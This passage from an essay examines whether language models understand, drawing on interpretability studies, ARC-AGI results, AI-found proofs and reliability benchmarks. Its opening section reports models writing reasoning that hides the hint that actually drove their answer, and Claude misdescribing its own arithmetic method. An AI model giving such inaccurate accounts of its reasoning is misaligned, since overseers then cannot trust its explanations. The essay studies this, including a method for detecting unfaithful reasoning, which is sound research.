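### What written reasoning adds

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Maar and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and others that such a system can't do principled reasoning on its own. A hard problem may need more steps than a model has layers.

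The limit is visible even in easy problems. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the intermediate results 21 and 42, and then the answer, 49, became prominent in successive layers. If the model had written "21" first, it could have started again from its first layer with that result available. Written reasoning therefore gives a model more computation and a place to keep its results.

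*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports evidence that models use written reasoning steps as a form of memory. When the researchers suppressed the internal states that a model was most ready to put into words, its performance on school mathematics problems suffered much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer directly. Presumably it could read in its own text what it would otherwise have had to keep in its internal activity.

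However, the steps a model writes don't always produce its answer. If a user wrongly hints that the answer to a question is B, a model may choose B because of the hint and then write an argument for B that never mentions the hint. Maar and colleagues cite 2023 work by Miles Turpin and others, in which models often justified wrong answers that the researchers had nudged them towards, and a 2025 study that found the same problem in newer reasoning models.

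One could test whether a model relies on its written calculation in a particular case by changing a step. If someone replaces "21" with "22", a model that relies on the calculation should answer 51. An answer of 49 would suggest that the model did not use the written step, although it might also have detected the error and corrected it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) instead proposes tracing the model's internal circuits behind selected parts of the written reasoning and comparing them with the text.

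Claude's false claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is a different problem, because Claude made the claim after giving the answer. Claude couldn't report its own method, but this isn't evidence that it misunderstood addition, since carrying the 1 is a valid explanation of why the sum is 95.

### Rules found during use

Everything described so far depends on methods that models learnt in training. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule during the test itself. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

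Language models that answered without reasoning first still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2026. Models that reasoned before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, did far better. This is some of the clearest evidence that the extra reasoning helps models solve problems, even if the written steps are not always an accurate record of that reasoning.

ARC-AGI-2 is harder for machines, but at least two untrained people solved each of its tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25% in the 2026 results, which the organisers released on 4 December.

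ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal themselves. The Decoder reported at the launch that every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% by September. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%.

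These scores depend on what we count as the system. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved, and its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. With that software, it also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

Astra's notes recorded where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In the standard set-up, these notes were its only record of earlier turns, so Astra almost certainly relied on them. They also included causal facts that Astra had learned by trying the controls rather than by reading about them. This shows that language models can learn what an intervention does, which is often doubted, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize points out that the games lack the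 complexity of the real world and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

### The mathematics of 2026

On an ability-based account, a system shows understanding by succeeding on new cases, and the hardest of these in 2026 came from mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents' computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, researchers used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

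Memorisation can't explain these results, because the proofs didn't exist before the agents produced them, though it might explain a correct answer about trap tubes. Blind search can't explain them either. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent would in a century, which is far too little to find the proofs by trying steps at random, so something was guiding the agents towards promising steps.

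It is less clear which system deserves the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the insight came from outside the agents. The computer check can't settle this, because it guarantees that a proof is correct whether or not anyone understands it.

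Going by Hills's list of abilities, we could also ask whether the system can explain in its own words why the speeds become infinite, and whether it can say what would happen without the outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case without the force on 20 November, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). But what two mathematicians can do with AI is weak evidence of what OpenAI's agents can do alone.

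Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal had objected to the race for famous problems on 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. Their statement is about what mathematics should aim for, so it doesn't show that they think AI systems understand nothing. An AI system could understand a proof it found very well even if mathematicians gained no understanding from it.

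### Does a circuit that computes a rule grasp it?

Beckmann and Queloz treat the circles a model uses for modular addition as a clear case of principled understanding, because one compact method replaced thousands of separate answers. But a pocket calculator also adds by a compact general method, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. They could reply that the model learned its method in training, whereas engineers built the calculator's method into it. Still, it is hard to see why this difference in history should matter to someone who defines understanding by a system's present organisation.

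A better test of whether a system grasps a rule or only computes it is what else it can do with the rule. Someone who grasped addition on a circle could work out what to add to 55 to get 13 by turning back 55 steps from 13, which leads to 71. The small model was never trained to answer that question. Researchers could train it briefly on subtraction and see whether it reused its circles or started from scratch. Until someone does, it is safer to say that the model computes the rule than that it grasps it. The case that Claude grasps addition is stronger, because it used the same addition feature for sums and for publication dates, and could use the result of one calculation in another.

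On Hills's account, the small model doesn't understand why 55 + 71 is 13, because it can't give or follow an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku could explain why 36 + 59 is 95, and its false description of its own method counts against its understanding of itself. Dennett would call the small model another example of competence without comprehension. Claude and Astra have broader skills, which on his view come closer to comprehension.

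The swapping experiments matter most to conceptual role theorists. Claude uses features for Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, and when researchers replace them with features for California, Claude answers the same question about Dallas with "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore play part of the role of a thought about Texas. In the France experiment, a single internal state took part in several inferences. More than half of the 192 swaps failed at normal strength, so these roles were either incomplete or only partly captured by the method.

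If understanding means grasping causal structure, Astra's notes are stronger evidence of it than anything found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they describe what depends on what in an unfamiliar game and led to successful action. Haiku's two-step chain from Dallas to Austin connects facts about geography but doesn't explain anything. Planning a rhyme is likewise evidence that the model prepares ahead, but not that it has a causal model.

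Grounding theorists can ask what makes the small model's states about numbers at all. If we double every number modulo 113, 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 110 + 29 = 26, which is also correct. The same holds for every correct sum, so a model that has seen only sums can't tell which symbol stands for 1 and which for 2. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, training may have given the circles the function of tracking sums, but this leaves open which numbers the sums are about. Claude has also read text that links number words to things, such as one sun and two eyes, which helps if second-hand connections count. Harnad would say they don't unless the system has some direct contact with things itself.

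Searle would point out that a person with a table of cosines could follow the small model's method and get 13 without knowing that she was adding. His critics would reply, as they did about the Chinese room, that she is only part of the system. The example does show that someone can carry out a method step by step without seeing what it is for.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the states that Claude can report and reason with to those that people can consciously access. The comparison is about what the states do. The paper takes no position on whether Claude experiences anything, which Bourget would still need to know. Haugeland would ask whether the agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result cared whether it was true, or only produced steps until a proof checker accepted them.

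## Mixed mechanisms and uneven performance

By the end of training, the small model that learnt modular addition had lost its memorised answers and relied on a general method. Larger models often keep both general methods and shortcuts, and both can affect the same answer. One could conclude from the shortcuts that such a model understands a subject less well, understands only part of it, or does not understand it at all.

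### Arithmetic from rough rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four open language models answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two problems' answers. In Llama3-8B, the components that mattered most accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it normally got right.

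The answer appeared in the later layers, where about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) did most of the computation for each operation. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a rule based on a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

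Enough rough rules can together pick out an exact answer. For 226 − 68, the rule about results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If a second rule favours results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and if a third favours results from 140 to 160, the only number that satisfies all three is 158.

When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall further because the remaining rules often still favoured the right answer. The sums Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer less support, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules.

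Pythia-6.9B is an open model with saved copies from different stages of training. The rules developed gradually in this model, and the researchers found no sign of a different method at any stage they examined. So unlike the small model, it apparently never moved from shortcuts to a general method.

On a causal-structure account, a model like this is somewhere between LOOK-UP and EQUATION. It falls short of EQUATION because many of Llama's neurons don't respond to sums that their rule should cover, whereas each circle in the small model gives a correct relation for every pair of numbers. The number of rules doesn't count against it, because the small model also combined several signals, one from each circle, and none was enough alone. Nikankin and colleagues add that they chose the kinds of rule by looking for patterns people can recognise, and that models which read numbers one digit at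 a time might work differently.

### Local rules on the Othello board

Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, but it may compute that representation with rough rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes one rule that applies when a player puts a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The model then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

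There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the model's layers detected about 75% of these almost perfectly. Other neurons mainly tracked how many moves the players had made, which helps because moves to the corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game. Lin and colleagues thought the model probably used only a collection of such rules, but they could not rule out that it had also learnt a compact algorithm.

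A commenter on their post objected that an algorithm can look like a collection of local rules. A short program that checks every square for legal moves runs a long series of local checks. If a network did all the checks at once, nothing would show that they came from one procedure. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. For Othello, such a description might be "look along every line from this square for trapped discs", with a separate copy for each square.

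This is a good reason not to conclude that a model lacks understanding just because it uses many local rules. The rule for A4 is better evidence of a shortcut because it gives the wrong result in some positions. But the model usually computes the right board and uses it, so its rough rules are compatible with having a world model.

### A valid argument that sounds wrong

Some shortcuts compete with a general method. Beckmann and Queloz cite 2025 work by Kim and others on syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Kim's team found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content could override that circuit.

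In one example, all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. The argument is valid as long as there are apples, but a model is less likely to accept it than an argument that apples are fruits because they are edible fruits. (The second argument concludes something about all apples, so a stricter comparison would change only the words and keep the form the same.)

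People judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a content effect, and Andrew Lampinen and others reported in 2024 that language models show it too.

The syllogism circuit raises the question of whether a hidden competence counts as understanding if another mechanism usually determines the answer. Researchers could suppress the content mechanisms and test the model on implausible arguments. If it then judged them correctly, its earlier failures would resemble those of someone who understands validity but gets distracted. If it still failed, even its correct answers had probably depended heavily on content.

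### Recitation, reusable structure and trust

Beckmann and Queloz also describe a method that Merullo and colleagues used in 2025 to separate mechanisms across a whole model. It depends on how much the model's average error rises when its weights change. Near the end of training, changing a weight by a small amount δ raises the error by roughly ½*c*δ², where *c* is the curvature.

Suppose one weight matters equally for all 1,000 passages in a sample, with a curvature of 1 for each, so its average curvature is 1. A second weight matters for only one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100 there and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.1, so it looks much less important, although changing it would badly damage the model's recall of that passage.

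When Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of a model, it became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. They interpreted this as separating recitation from "shared, reusable structure".

That isn't the same as separating shortcuts from understanding. Someone who forgot where Lisbon is would lose knowledge, not a shortcut. On Kelp's account, which measures understanding partly by how much a person knows, they would understand European geography slightly less well.

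Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They conclude that we have less reason to trust a model than a person with the same record of success. We expect a person who has grasped a few principles to apply them to new cases. A model's success doesn't show whether it relies on such principles or on many shallow rules, and even when it has a good circuit, other mechanisms may determine the output.

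This conclusion is about trust, and Beckmann and Queloz still hold that models can understand some things. The conclusion is most convincing for unfamiliar cases that nobody can check. We trust a pocket calculator simply because of its long record of right answers, and a mathematician can rely on a computer-checked proof without trusting the system that found it.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

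If separate mechanisms handle related tasks, a model could explain a concept well but be unable to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" explains why a short exam can work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to reveal it. A keystone is a smallest set of questions about a concept that nobody who misunderstands it in a human way could answer entirely correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but gets some other definitions or examples of the concept wrong.

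The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether something was an example of it in about 27% of cases. (The published rate is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) They also failed 40% of the time both at producing an example under certain constraints and at editing one. The failure rate for producing examples ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.

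In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a separate conversation. Across nine models, the judgement differed from the intended category about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini.

These results are less decisive than the name "potemkin" suggests. People can also recite a definition they can't apply, which is why Hills requires several abilities. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by adding correct classifications to the keystone, but this improved later performance only modestly. But they did not give people the same tasks, relying instead on examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make. Some tasks also required extra skills, such as hearing a rhyme, which is harder for a system that receives tokens instead of sounds. Newer models have since replaced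 all the models they tested.

Their framework is also stricter than it needs to be. An exam would work for models if every possible misunderstanding led to at least one wrong answer, even if models misunderstood things in ways people never do. The framework also assumes that each model has a single interpretation, *f*, but a model that rejects its own examples may not. It may have one mechanism for defining a concept and another for recognising examples, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku explained addition one way and did it another.

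### Right nearly every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Questions in the same group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools.

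On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, making 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

To calculate this, suppose that a model answers a question correctly on *c* of its six attempts. The chance that four attempts picked from the six are all correct is

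C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. With five correct attempts out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The score for a group is the product of the scores for its four questions, so a single mistake can be costly.

However, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes came from a few questions that it always got wrong. It was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If every try had carried the same independent risk of error, it would have got 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). The actual figure was 92.4% because the errors were concentrated.

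Those questions rarely showed that a model lacked a whole skill. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but there were few failures on the other three. Something about that version misled models that could use the skill elsewhere.

Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed condition. These are the clearest signs of a shortcut, and they were fairly rare. (Another language model assigned the causes, and a second one agreed with it on 84% of cases.)

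*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger visual gap in slightly older models. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of 85 puzzles, while three people averaged 96.1%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. People answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, but they saw only one question from each group and answered it once. If their errors were independent, they would answer 16 in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since people tend to repeat their answers, but nobody measured it, so assuming that people would score 100% means comparing the models with an idealised human.

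### Noticing and overriding a shortcut

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts too, but argue that people have a distinctive ability to override them and look for simpler, more general explanations. Someone who starts to reject the argument about apples can remember that a valid argument may have absurd premises, and then check its form.

Extra reasoning gives models something similar, at least for some tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on groups of questions about mathematics and following rules when it reasoned only briefly, and 97.5% when it reasoned for longer, on the measure that requires 16 correct answers. This improvement makes it harder to maintain that a model is stuck with the first answer its mechanisms produce. It doesn't prove that the model noticed and rejected a shortcut, because the model may just have carried out more steps.

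On visual questions, the same change raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Reasoning about a picture doesn't help much if the model has misperceived it. A person who suspects a miscount can look again and point to each object in turn, whereas the models had no tools for marking or enlarging the picture.

Another mechanism can also override a model's reasoning just before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, nearly all from small models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right answer and then wrote a different one.

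### Three ways of scoring a mixed system

We could score a mixed system by its average across all attempts, by its weakest link, or separately for each topic. The table gives these scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The weakest-link and topic scores count a group only if all 16 answers are right.

| Model | Average | Weakest link | Mathematics and rules | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
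|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.4% | 67.9% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is ahead on average, Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead on the weakest-link score, and no model leads on every topic. The differences are too small to show which model is better, but the same model looks clearly different depending on the scoring method. Gemini 4 Carbon's average is almost perfect, but its topic scores show that it is unreliable with pictures, despite being almost perfect at mathematics and rules.

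Averaging suits an ability-based account that defines understanding by how reliably a system succeeds. On this account, shortcuts lower a system's degree of understanding only when they cause mistakes. Dennett's interpretationism also tends to favor averaging, because we may still be able to predict a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it even if it makes occasional mistakes. But an average depends on the mix of questions. This exam has almost three times as many questions about vision as about reasoning and language, and a different balance would change the result.

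Hills requires all six of her abilities, so her account supports a weakest-link rule across abilities, but not across attempts, because someone can have an ability and still make a slip. Mancoridis and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a system that misclassifies even one example has not interpreted the concept correctly. Few people would understand a concept as loose as analogy by that standard, so it seems too strict for deciding whether someone understands a concept outright.

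A causal-structure account supports scoring understanding by topic, because a system can have a good internal model of one subject and none of another. Chen and colleagues similarly advise limiting claims about understanding to what the evidence supports. For example, one might say that a model recognises objects in pictures but can't reliably count them when they overlap, rather than that it understands pictures.

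If we narrow the topic too far, though, every success counts as understanding something. LOOK-UP, for example, would understand falls of exactly two seconds. Since understanding involves seeing connections, a topic has to be broad enough to contain some. Subtraction with numbers below 1,000 is probably broad enough, even if a model's method doesn't extend to larger numbers.

None of these methods helps on Searle's or Bourget's account, because a system that doesn't meet their conditions has no understanding to score. Grounding theorists can use any of these methods, because a state can be about coffee mugs and still misrepresent how many there are.

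Scoring by topic fits most of the evidence best, because the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* were concentrated in certain kinds of question. It works less well for syllogisms, because validity doesn't depend on what an argument is about, so believable arguments are not a separate topic within logic. If a model's answers follow content whenever content and form conflict, it has a poor understanding of validity at best, even if it contains a circuit that processes form correctly.
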